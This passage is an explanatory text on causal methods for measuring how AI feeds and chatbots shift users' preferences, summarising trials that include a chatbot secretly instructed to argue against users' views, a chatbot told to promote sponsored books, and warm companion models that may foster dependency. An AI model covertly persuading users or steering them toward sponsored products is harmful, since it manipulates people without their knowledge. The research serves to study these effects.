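Here x_t is 1 if the treatment is on at time t and 0 if it is off. One exposure has an effect of g₀ immediately, g₁ one period later, and so on. In Ruth's example, g₀ is 0.10 and g₁ is 0.10ρ. The remainder, e_t, is the missing history, meaning what her interest would have been if the agent had never been on. It can change in any way, including a jump when she changes jobs, as long as the treatment does not affect it. If researchers knew all the g's, they could subtract the agent's effects from her readings and recover e_t.

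This result depends on the assumption that effects add up and never depend on timing, so a tenth month of finance stories must have the same effect as the first. If the effect is permanent, this soon becomes impossible, because six additions of 0.10 would take Ruth from 0.50 past the top of the scale. Researchers could use a model in which the effect levels off, but they would then have to assume how it levels off.

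### Many small randomizations

A micro-randomized trial randomizes each participant repeatedly, often hundreds of times. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes one for HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive people to walk. At five moments a day for 42 days, the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6, unless the person was driving or otherwise unavailable. The researchers counted the steps each person took in the 30 minutes after each of these moments.

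The quantity such a trial estimates is the causal excursion effect, which in its simplest form is

E[Y_{t+1}(Ā_{t−1}, 1) − Y_{t+1}(Ā_{t−1}, 0)]

where Ā_{t−1} is the random sequence of treatments a person has received so far, and 1 and 0 stand for sending or not sending a suggestion now. No washout is necessary. Because chance decides who gets a suggestion at a given moment, people with and without one have similar histories on average, and the lingering effects of earlier suggestions cancel out.

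However, the result is an average over people, and it depends on how often the trial treated them. Qian and colleagues point out that one more suggestion may do little for people who already get four a day but more for people who get one every other day. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains that developers can use the effect to judge whether to send more or fewer suggestions than the trial did.

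A micro-randomized trial is less useful for measuring long-term change. Suppose the first finance story a user sees permanently raises their interest by 0.10 and later stories add nothing. If each user has a 0.6 chance of seeing one at each decision point, 99% will have seen one before the sixth. The trial would find an average effect of about 0.001 at the sixth, even though almost every user is 0.10 above where they would have been without any finance stories. *MCMTC*, a framework for choosing between trial designs, recommends micro-randomized trials for short-term questions, such as whether a prompt prevents a lapse in the next three hours. It recommends randomizing less often to measure the effects of weeks or months of treatment.

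*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a language model. Over five weeks, 25 psychotherapy students practised on simulated patients, and after each session the system randomly assigned one of four review activities. One activity combined AI feedback with reflection on particular things the student had said. Students rated it 1.29 points higher on a seven-point scale than general reflection without feedback. The trial could detect this difference with a median of seven randomizations per student, but it averaged immediate ratings across students and did not estimate how any one student would have developed without the tool.

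Switchback experiments turn a treatment on and off for a whole system, such as every driver and rider in a city. Liang and Recht report that Netflix and LinkedIn use such designs to test their algorithms, in one case at 30-minute intervals. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) describes a related test in which a coin toss at each search decides which of two ranking systems picks first, and reports no carryover from one experiment to the next. Frequent switching suits a company that wants to know which results people prefer now.

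Carryover makes switchbacks much less efficient. Hu and Wager's *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that the error of a standard switchback can shrink no faster than T^(−1/3), where T is its length, compared with T^(−1/2) without carryover. Halving the error would therefore require an experiment eight times as long, rather than four times. Discarding the readings just after each switch almost restores the faster rate.

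Their proof assumes that the influence of past treatments fades exponentially, which rules out effects that accumulate or persist. The assumption is reasonable for ride-sharing, where a bad match stops mattering once drivers finish their trips and new requests come in, but a reader who has become interested in finance may have no reason to return to their earlier preferences. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) makes fewer assumptions about outcomes, but its test is valid only if the experimenter correctly specifies how long carryover lasts.

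### Feedback and hidden preferences

A feed that adapts to its user adds another difficulty. Ruth's feed, for example, might start with a pool of one finance story and one local story. Every morning it picks a story from the pool at random, Ruth reads it, and the feed adds another of the same kind. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. In the long run, the share of finance stories in the pool is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. If two identical copies of Ruth used identical feeds, their shares of finance stories would end up 33 percentage points apart on average, purely because of which stories came up early on.

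Repeated measurements do not average out this kind of luck. In the simplest N-of-1 model, each period brings new chance events, so a longer trial is more informative. In the urn, the first few mornings affect all the later ones, so a year of readings still describes only one of the many courses Ruth's interests could have taken. Conversations with a chatbot can also diverge in this way because each reply depends on what the user has already said, as Fresh and Shin (2026) point out in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* A chatbot may also carry information from one conversation to the next. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a five-day study in which some participants sought relationship advice from a model that used what they had disclosed earlier. Turning such a model off for a month would not reset it unless someone also deleted its memory.

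Inferring preferences from clicks can also mislead researchers. Liang and Recht describe how control engineers separate a system's hidden state, s, from its measured output, y:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t, ε_t)

y_t = h(s_t, x_t, ε_t)

The feed (x) can affect Ruth's clicks (y) by changing her preferences (s), and it also determines which stories she can click on. Suppose she clicks on three in ten of the finance stories she sees. The agent's feed shows her ten a day and the random feed shows her two, so her finance clicks fall from 3 a day to 0.6 when the company switches feeds. The company might conclude that her interest had washed out, although her taste had not changed. Counting clicks per story shown would correct for the number of stories, but the agent also picks the finance stories most likely to appeal to her, so her click rate could still fall after the switch.

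Surveys avoid this problem but have others. In the trial by Louie and colleagues, students rated the review activity after only 91 of 171 practice sessions. In the session after the activity they rated highest, they made less use of strong questions, one of the skills the course taught. Ratings and behaviour could therefore lead researchers to opposite conclusions about the same activity.

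## What randomized trials of AI systems measure

A company can avoid carryover by showing the agent's feed to one large group of users and the baseline feed to another, so that each user sees only one feed. If users are assigned to the groups at random, comparing the groups also cancels out drift. Researchers have run trials like this on tens of thousands of people, mostly with chatbots, and have measured opinions, voting intentions, petition signatures, purchases and the desire for an AI companion. Some of these are preferences, while others are beliefs, or behaviour that can change while preferences stay the same.

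### What random assignment identifies

The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned to the agent's system, whether or not people use it. If half the users in the agent group never open the feed and the other half each gain 0.10 in interest, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.05. A company deciding whether to launch the feed needs this number because many people would ignore the feed after launch too.

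Random assignment also identifies conditional average effects, as long as researchers define the groups by facts recorded before assignment. Among readers under 30, for example, the feeds are still assigned at random. This doesn't work for groups defined by later behaviour. If the agent's feed drives casual readers away, the people still reading in month three will be more interested on average in the agent group than in the baseline group. The feed would then seem to have raised their interest even if it had changed nobody's.

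Like the simple average, these estimates rely on the assumption that users don't affect one another (no interference). Fresh and Shin point out that a chatbot can violate this assumption even if its users never meet. For example, a chatbot that learns from its conversations might use arguments that worked on people who distrust elections when it talks to the next such person, so what that person hears would depend on who came before. Researchers can prevent this by keeping the system fixed during the trial. But when a whole city uses the same chatbot, its users also influence each other, and a trial on strangers from different places doesn't measure that part of the effect.

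### What counts as the treatment in a conversation

A conversation is harder to study than a pill because the person who receives it also helps to create it. Fresh and Shin imagine a trial of whether an uncivil chatbot changes people's attitudes towards democratic institutions. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both randomly assigned the uncivil version. The therapist soon calms the exchange, while the troll escalates it by replying with an insult. Because of who they are, they have very different conversations despite getting the same assignment.

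Fresh and Shin therefore distinguish several causal quantities that people might call "the effect of the conversation".

| Quantity | Question | Does randomizing users identify the average effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | What changes if a user gets one version of the trial instead of another? | Yes |
| Conversational policy | What changes if one rule for generating replies replaces another? | Yes, if the rule stays the same for everyone who gets it |
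| Single message | What changes if one reply is different and everything before it is the same? | No, unless researchers also randomize that reply |
| Realized conversation | What changes if a user has this whole conversation instead of that one? | No |

A conversational policy is a chatbot's version of the agent policy, π. It maps the conversation so far to the next message, or to a probability distribution over possible messages. A trial can vary more than the policy, for instance by also showing one group a warning label. The same policy can produce a long argument with one person and a short chat with another, so its average effect combines many different conversations. Researchers can estimate that effect without knowing what anyone said.

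Researchers face a problem if they want to measure the effect of a single message. Suppose therapists trust institutions more than trolls do and also draw more polite replies from the chatbot. People who received polite replies would then show more trust even if the chatbot's politeness had no effect. Comparing only people whose conversations had been identical up to the reply would help, but few conversations are identical, and the text may not reveal everything relevant about the person.

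Researchers can instead randomize the reply at a given turn, much as a micro-randomized trial randomizes when to send a prompt. This identifies the average effect of one reply compared with another at those turns. It still doesn't isolate the effect of incivility, because an uncivil reply may also be more emotional or sound less expert. To estimate the effect of a whole conversation, researchers would have to assume that people end up in different conversations as if by chance, which is plainly false for the therapist and the troll.

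### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in secret

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a conversational policy in something close to ordinary use. They built a chatbot platform with features such as web search and voice, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 enrolled. After about four weeks of use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups:

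- 1,422 people got a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally.
- 1,106 people got the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people got the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that overtly tried to change their view.

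The researchers paid all three groups to hold at least ten conversations a week. The main outcome was the average answer to three survey questions about basic income, which measured stated policy preferences.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved these preferences by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, towards the side that the chatbot argued. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from about zero to 0.069 standard deviations. The single overt conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. When Velez and colleagues treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, stealth persuasion shifted 1% of votes, which was indistinguishable from zero, and the overt conversation shifted 21%.

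Participants also answered one question about basic income in each of seven weekly surveys. Their answers provide weekly estimates of the average gap between people's preference trajectories under the two policies. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations. None was distinguishable from zero, and they showed no clear sign of growing.

One reason was that the argument rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the stealth group still never encountered basic income. The sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt conversation.

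The timing of the survey also favoured the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. Among people who had an opening for a basic-income argument within 24 hours of the final survey, the stealth effect was 0.099. Velez and colleagues warn against reading this as causal, because they defined the group by what people did during the trial. Openings were about as common with the stealth instructions as without them, which is reassuring, but the kinds of people who had them could still differ.

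Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the effect was so small. An earlier pilot on the same platform gives some evidence of how long such effects last. They randomly assigned all 4,423 people to a chatbot that argued that social media is good for mental health or to one that gave both sides, and paid them to discuss the topic. Compared with the balanced chatbot, the one-sided one shifted answers, mostly beliefs about harm, by 0.17 standard deviations while the pilot was running. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, after about nine weeks. Unlike Ruth's own record, the pilot had a comparison group to show the average drift.

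The stealth policy also made people slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations), and slightly less willing to keep using it. The trial estimated the effect of the whole policy, so the measured effect includes any resistance this suspicion caused.

### Who was easier to persuade

Velez and colleagues planned comparisons of 17 subgroups before they saw the results. The effect was larger among people who, before the trial, had used the platform most heavily or had used AI moderately, but most differences between subgroups were not statistically distinguishable. People who trusted the platform beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and those who did not moved by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

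Even a trial this large is too small for fine distinctions of this kind. The standard error of the overall effect, a measure of its likely sampling error, was 0.018. If researchers split the sample into two equal halves, the standard error is about 0.025 for each half and about 0.036 for the difference between them. A difference would have to exceed roughly 0.07, twice the overall effect, to stand out clearly from chance. The results are therefore consistent with sizeable differences between groups and with none.

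The researchers also predicted who would give the chatbot the most openings to raise basic income. They fed people's conversations from before the trial to the chatbot with the stealth instructions, to see how often it would have raised the subject. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but the effect on their views was no larger.

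### Movements in opposite directions

Velez and colleagues counted a change of view as positive if it went towards the side the chatbot had argued to that person. The chatbot argued for basic income to 519 people, mostly opponents, and against it to 903, mostly supporters. Opponents moved 0.057 standard deviations towards the policy, and supporters moved 0.022 away from it. If the researchers had simply measured support for basic income, these movements would have almost cancelled out, leaving an average, weighted by group size, of about 0.006 instead of 0.034.

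The researchers could choose the right sign because they had written the instructions for each person's chatbot and knew which way it was pushing. A feed trained to get clicks has no such instructions. It might draw Ruth towards finance and her neighbour away from it, and nobody would know beforehand which change to count as positive. Even with the correct signs, some changes can cancel out, as when an argument against basic income persuades one supporter and irritates another into firmer support.

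### The effect on people who heard the argument

If hardly anyone heard the argument, a small average effect could conceal a large effect on those who did. Velez and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on compliers, the people who would hear the argument if assigned to the stealth chatbot but not otherwise. Assignment raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of assignment on people's views by its effect on exposure gives

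0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

or 0.068 before rounding. This is still less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation, so rare exposure doesn't explain the whole gap.

Dividing the average effect of assignment by the compliers' share of the population gives the average effect on compliers if two assumptions hold, in addition to random assignment and no interference. Exclusion means that assignment affects people's views only by changing whether they hear the argument. Monotonicity means that nobody would hear the argument from the ordinary chatbot but miss it with the stealth one. Under these assumptions, assignment can change only compliers' views, so its average effect across everyone is the average effect on compliers multiplied by their share of the population.

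Monotonicity is a claim about individuals, because it concerns what one person would hear under each policy. It is a mild assumption in this trial. Fewer than 1% of people with the ordinary chatbot had a conversation that argued the relevant side, so at most about 1% could have heard the argument only from that chatbot.

The assumption is much riskier when both policies often produce the experience in question. Fresh and Shin give the example of a researcher who uses an uncivil chatbot to make people more engaged. Incivility might draw some people in and put others off. Suppose it engages 30% of people who would otherwise have been bored, and bores 20% who would otherwise have been engaged. Suppose also that engagement moves people towards a certain view, by 0.10 in the larger group and 0.20 in the smaller one. The calculation would be

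(0.30 × 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = −0.10

The estimate is negative even though engagement moves everyone in the positive direction. The experimental averages alone would not reveal the mistake.

Even when the assumptions hold, the complier estimate is an average over a group whose members researchers cannot fully identify, because a complier who got the ordinary chatbot looks the same as someone who would never have raised a relevant topic with either version.

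### Votes, petitions and books

Most persuasion trials resemble the overt conversation more than the eight weeks of ordinary use. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues measured how people in three countries said they would vote. In the United States, talking to a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris rather than Donald Trump raised the share of people who said they would vote for Harris by 3.1 percentage points. Comparable conversations raised stated support for Mark Carney in Canada by 8.4 points and for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland by 9.5. Each baseline was a chatbot arguing for the opponent, so a comparison with a neutral chatbot might well have given smaller effects.

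Lin and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote, on a 100-point scale. Among Trump supporters who started below 100, the pro-Trump chatbot raised this likelihood by 4.0 points relative to the pro-Harris one. Among those who had already answered 100, the difference was 0.8 points. Comparing these groups is valid because they are based on answers given before the conversation, although the researchers chose the dividing line afterwards.

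They looked for other differences with a causal forest, an algorithm that searches many measured characteristics for groups with different average effects. Its estimate for any one voter is still an average over voters who are similar on those characteristics.

Voting intentions may not predict action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots encourage British adults to sign real petitions. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with conversations on a neutral topic. In the second experiment, support for the petition's cause also rose by 0.15 standard deviations.

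In the first experiment, the combinations of AI model and conversation type that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. But giving people information about the issue had the largest effect of any strategy on attitudes and the smallest on signing, which suggests that attitudes and signing respond to different things.

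These correlations compare experimental conditions, so they don't show whether the chatbot changed the attitudes of the same people it caused to sign. Showing that would require knowing both effects for each person. An exploratory analysis partly answers the question. The chatbot changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and it increased signing mainly among those who had. Many signers probably acted on a preference they already held. A company that inferred preferences from behaviour alone could mistake their signing for a change in what they wanted.

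In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study. They randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored". When readers used a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. This was not distinguishably higher, so the chat format alone made little difference. The share rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books. Warning readers and labelling the books reduced it only to 55.5%.

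The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so they could measure how much the chatbot moved readers towards the books it promoted without knowing each reader's taste. It is less clear whether the chatbot changed those tastes. Readers could keep their chosen book or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no distinguishable difference between the groups. Readers who took the chatbot's suggestion may have come to want that book, or the chatbot may have steered them between books they would have liked equally. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of readers keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books.

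Evidence from political persuasion suggests that a chatbot that knows its user has a modest advantage, smaller than some people fear. An earlier study by Kobi Hackenburg and others, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), measured attitudes on political issues. *Tailored to you* reports that personalising the arguments in that study had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, its later training or the rhetorical strategy in its instructions.

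### Trials that last days or weeks

The five-day study of relationship advice in *Tailored to you* randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots. One had a summary of a survey the person had filled in, another could draw on their earlier conversations, and the third had only the current conversation. The outcomes were mostly attitudes towards AI and human advisers, and how much people disclosed. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the chatbot or how comfortable they were asking it for advice.

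Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and find it more useful. *Tailored to you* attributes these changes mainly to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but random assignment doesn't support it because every group used a chatbot. Testing it would require a comparison group that didn't use one.

The trial also found that, after the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with the unpersonalised one. At that point, the version with memory had no earlier conversations to remember. The researchers suspect that its additional instructions about how to personalise were responsible. The trial measured the effect of the whole policy, including features that the condition's name didn't mention.

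It is even harder to tell who is easy to persuade from a trial without an untreated group. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 770 Italians to one of four language models. Each participant discussed the same topic with the assigned model once a week for four weeks, and after each conversation rated how much it had changed their opinion. In a statistical model, personality, trust in AI and other characteristics accounted for about a third of the variation in these ratings. Carrillo and colleagues concluded that people who trusted AI more, were more agreeable and extraverted, and enjoyed thinking more were more susceptible.

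However, they predicted only reported change. People who trust AI may be more ready to say it influenced them, and some opinions might have changed over the month without the chatbot. To estimate how persuasion varies with trust, researchers would need to compare people who used the chatbot with equally trusting people who did not, at both higher and lower levels of trust.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to measuring preferences as they develop. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and asked them to talk to it every weekday for four weeks.

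People at first rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, the warmer versions increased people's desire for future AI companionship by 5.8 points relative to the colder ones, after the researchers adjusted for how much people had wanted it at the start. In a separate trial with a single conversation, the difference a month later was too small to detect. So the effect may require repeated use, although people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

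Kirk and colleagues also measured beliefs and behaviour. The warmer versions raised agreement that AI is really conscious by 4.9 points. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, but the warmer versions did not clearly increase that share overall. They also did not detectably affect people's emotional or social health. Several effects, including the one on desire for companionship, were strongest with a moderately warm version rather than the warmest one.

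The researchers also tracked how engaging and likeable each participant found the chatbot ("liking") and how sad they felt when conversations ended ("wanting"). For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency. The study observed each of these people with only one version of the chatbot, and some might have shown the same pattern with a colder version, since sadness at ending conversations rose in every condition, especially in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access.

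Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who got a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person would show the pattern. The 23 is the reciprocal of an average effect of about 4 percentage points, so it also doesn't reveal how many people the warmer versions caused to show the pattern and how many they prevented from showing it.

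## What an average leaves open about individuals

A trial cannot show exactly how many people a system moved in each direction, but its results put limits on both numbers. These limits are often wide, but researchers can narrow them by measuring more about each person or by making assumptions about how the same person would respond to each of two policies.

### What two percentages rule out

In the running example, 50% of users would favour personal finance under the baseline policy and 60% would favour it under the agent policy. Let t be the share of users whom the agent policy moves towards the topic, and a the share whom it moves away. The average effect gives the difference between them:

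t − a = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

Everyone whom the policy moves away would have favoured the topic under the baseline, so a cannot exceed 50%. These users also don't favour it under the agent policy, so a cannot exceed 40% either. If p₀ is the share who favour the topic under the baseline and p₁ the share under the agent policy, the general rule is

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ a ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Here, *a* is between 0% and 40%. Since *t* is always 10 points higher than *a*, the policy moved between 10% and 50% of users towards the topic and changed between 10% and 90% of users in total. Populations A and B are the two extremes, and every case in between fits the results equally well.

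Large average effects leave less doubt about individuals. In the book-choosing experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22.4% of readers chose a sponsored book with a search engine, and 61.2% did with a chatbot that promoted those books. Ignoring sampling error, the bounds imply that the chatbot moved between 38.8% and 61.2% of readers to a sponsored book. So at least 63% of the readers who chose one with the chatbot would not have done so with the search engine. For users in Ruth's position, the range was one in six to five in six.

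These bounds assume that users don't influence each other. Choi proves that the lower limit on the share of people affected holds even if they do, as long as "affected" includes the effects of other people's treatment, but the upper limit does not. In one of Choi's examples, each person's outcome depends on whether the number of treated people is odd or even. The treatment affects all 100 people, but the results look just like those of an ordinary experiment in which it affected only 40.

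### Narrower bounds from measured characteristics

Kallus studies outcomes that are clearly good or bad, such as finding a job, and calls the share of people whom a change makes worse off the fraction negatively affected. Kallus calculates the bounds on this fraction separately for each group of people who share measured characteristics, then averages them. An interest in finance is neither good nor bad, but the same arithmetic applies to the share of users whom the feed moves away from it.

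Suppose half the users in the running example had often read finance stories before the trial.

| | Favour it under baseline | Favour it under agent policy | Fewest moved away | Most moved away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past finance readers | 80% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Other users | 20% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| All users | 50% | 60% | 0% | 15% |

The overall percentages are unchanged, but the policy can now have moved at most 15% of users away from the topic, down from 40%, and changed the preferences of at most 40% of users in total, down from 90%. The bounds are tighter because past reading predicts preferences well. If the company had split its users by month of birth instead, each group would probably have shown the overall 50% and 60%, and the bounds would have stayed the same.

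The lower limit is still zero because the average effect is positive in both groups. It rises only if the average effect is negative in some group. For example, if past finance readers had fallen from 80% to 70% while the others rose from 20% to 50%, the overall figures would again be 50% and 60%, but the policy must have moved at least 10% of past finance readers away, or 5% of all users.

A policy can have a positive average effect in every group and still move some people the other way. Among the past finance readers in the table, the feed might have won over all 20% who would otherwise not have cared about finance while putting off 10% who would have. The subgroup effects in chatbot trials are also averages, so they don't rule out opposite effects either. Giving each group the policy with the better average result doesn't solve the problem. Kallus shows that such a choice might harm nobody,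 but that the data can almost never rule out harm.

A company could remove the uncertainty by dividing its users into smaller groups only if it knew enough to predict with certainty what each user would prefer under at least one of the two feeds. Kallus proves that the data determine the fraction negatively affected only if, in almost every group, everyone would have the same outcome under at least one of the policies.

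Good predictors can still narrow the range of possible answers a lot. In 2005, researchers randomly chose people in a Virginia county to receive a free subscription offer for the *Washington Post*, then checked who voted in the 2006 elections. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) uses data on 2,400 people to estimate a range for the share of those who would not otherwise have voted but did so because of the offer. The voting rates alone put that share between 5.6% and 96.6%. Adding 43 characteristics recorded beforehand, including past voting, lowers the upper limit to 36.5%. The true share could still be zero, because the average effect on turnout was only 2.9 points and not statistically significant.

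The same analysis shows that relying on a prediction model can make the bounds too narrow. When the researchers treated the predictions of two machine-learning models as correct, the lower bound rose above 15%, which is implausible given such a small average effect. Their preferred method gives bounds that are valid even if the model is wrong, but they are wider.

### Assuming that nobody moves the other way

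The simplest way to remove the remaining uncertainty is to assume monotonicity, meaning here that the agent policy moves nobody away from the topic. Then a is zero, t equals the average effect of 10%, and the users must be population A. Exactly one in six users in Ruth's position would be interested only because of the feed. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, call this fraction the backward persuasion rate. They show that without monotonicity, the same calculation gives only the lowest possible value of the fraction.

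Monotonicity is less informative about individual changes when researchers measure preferences on a scale. Suppose 0 means disliking finance, 1 means being neutral and 2 means liking it. Under the baseline, one user is at 0 and another is at 1. Under the agent policy, one is at 1 and one is at 2. Each user may have moved up a level, or the first may have moved from 0 to 2 while the second stayed at 1. Nobody moved down in either case, so both are consistent with monotonicity.

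Koch and Imai (2026), in *A General Framework for Identifying the Joint Potential Outcome Distribution*, work out exactly when assumptions like this are enough. A response type is a pairing of a baseline outcome with an agent outcome. They show that a trial of two policies, using a scale with L levels, cannot determine the share of every type if the assumptions allow more than 2L − 1 types. With a yes-or-no preference the limit is three, and monotonicity leaves exactly three. With a seven-point scale the limit is 13, but monotonicity leaves 28. Assuming also that nobody moves up by more than one level reduces the number to 13 and determines all the shares. But a company would have little reason to believe that assumption holds for a feed that people use for months.

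Researchers who study persuasion call monotonicity "no backlash". *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) lists distrust, annoyance and perceived coercion as reasons a message might push someone the opposite way. Whether the assumption is reasonable also depends on the outcome. In *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, Jun and Lee (2025) apply it to televised election debates, where the outcome is whether people vote the way they said they intended to before the election. They think a debate may help people make up their minds and is unlikely to confuse them. They contrast this with a 1989 debate in Brazil that many people considered biased. That debate could have made voters abandon the candidate they had already named, which would violate monotonicity if the treatment were access to the debate.

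For a chatbot that argues for one side, monotonicity may be roughly right, although some users will dislike being pushed. It is much less plausible for a feed that adapts to its users. Such a feed has limited space each morning, so if it learns that Ruth's neighbour likes gardening, it will show him less finance than a random feed would. A fall in the average interest of any group would refute monotonicity. A rise in every group would not confirm it, because the average effect is also positive in Population B, where monotonicity fails.

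A different assumption, rank preservation, lets us calculate the effect on Ruth herself. Under this assumption, each person would have the same outcome rank under both policies. Suppose Ruth's interest in finance is 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, higher than that of 70% of users with the agent's feed. With the baseline feed, she would also have ranked above 70% of users. If the value at that rank in the baseline group is 0.55, the effect on Ruth is 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07.

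Callaway calls this a very strong assumption because it does not allow even two people to swap places. For job loss, it means nobody who would have been among the highest earners could end up unemployed or in a part-time job. The assumption is no easier to believe for preferences. An adaptive feed strengthens different interests in different people, which changes how those people rank. Luck can also change their ranking, as with the two identical copies of Ruth in Pólya's urn.

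### Limiting the correlation between the two outcomes

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, make a weaker assumption than monotonicity. They set limits on ρ, the correlation between a person's outcomes under the two policies. For a yes-or-no outcome, this one number determines the share whom the policy moves away:

a = p₀(1 − p₁) − ρ√[p₀(1 − p₀)p₁(1 − p₁)]

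In the running example, the share of users the policy moved away, a, is about 0.20 − 0.245ρ, where ρ is the correlation. The correlation is 0.82 in population A and −0.82 in population B. If we assume it is not negative, the policy moved at most 20% of users away, half the original limit. Making the same assumption separately for past finance readers and other users lowers the limit to 11%.

| Assumptions, beyond a valid randomized trial | Moved away | Moved towards | Changed in total |
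|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–40% | 10–50% | 10–90% |
| None, using the two groups | 0–15% | 10–25% | 10–40% |
| Correlation not negative | 0–20% | 10–30% | 10–50% |
| Correlation not negative in either group | 0–11% | 10–21% | 10–32% |
| Monotonicity | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Wu and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that a person's two possible outcomes are positively correlated. In medicine, a patient's general health affects how they fare with or without a drug. Preferences probably work similarly, since someone's income and temperament would affect their interest in finance whichever feed they used. The assumption is harder to defend within narrow groups, because people in the same group already share many of the characteristics that would produce the correlation.

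If the correlation ρ is at most 0.5, the policy must have moved at least 8% of users away from finance, even though its average effect was positive. Wu and colleagues suggest that experts could supply such limits on ρ. For a new AI system, it is hard to see how experts would know them, because nobody has observed the same users under both policies. A company could still try a range of values for ρ and report how much its conclusions change.

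### Using earlier preferences

Earlier records can also narrow the range, as past earnings did in Callaway's study of job loss. Knowing how past earnings relate to earnings with and without job loss limits how those two outcomes can relate to each other. Without the earlier records, between 0% and 81% of displaced workers could have earned more than if they had kept their jobs. Using the records raised the estimated lower bound to 10%.

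Callaway assumes a stable link between one period and the next, which would be doubtful for preferences because someone may have settled tastes one year and changing ones the next. A randomized trial doesn't need this assumption, because the baseline group shows directly how earlier preferences relate to later ones when people don't use the agent's feed. A survey before the trial then provides one more measured characteristic, probably the most useful one if people's tastes would be fairly stable without the feed.

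Researchers can in principle recover the whole joint distribution if they have a characteristic that meets two conditions given in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*. It must predict people's preferences under the baseline, and among people with the same baseline preference, it must be unrelated to their preference under the agent policy.

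To see how this works, let q₀ be the chance that someone who would not favour finance under the baseline would favour it under the agent policy. Let q₁ be the same chance for someone who would favour it under the baseline. If past reading meets both conditions, q₀ and q₁ are the same for past finance readers and for other users, so

0.2q₀ + 0.8q₁ = share of past finance readers who favour finance under the agent policy

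0.8q₀ + 0.2q₁ = share of other users who favour finance under the agent policy

Suppose the trial found shares of 80% and 40%. Solving the two equations gives q₀ = 27% and q₁ = 93%, which means the policy moved 13% of all users towards finance and 3% away. But with the shares of 90% and 30% in the earlier table, q₁ would be 110%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so past reading must violate the second condition.

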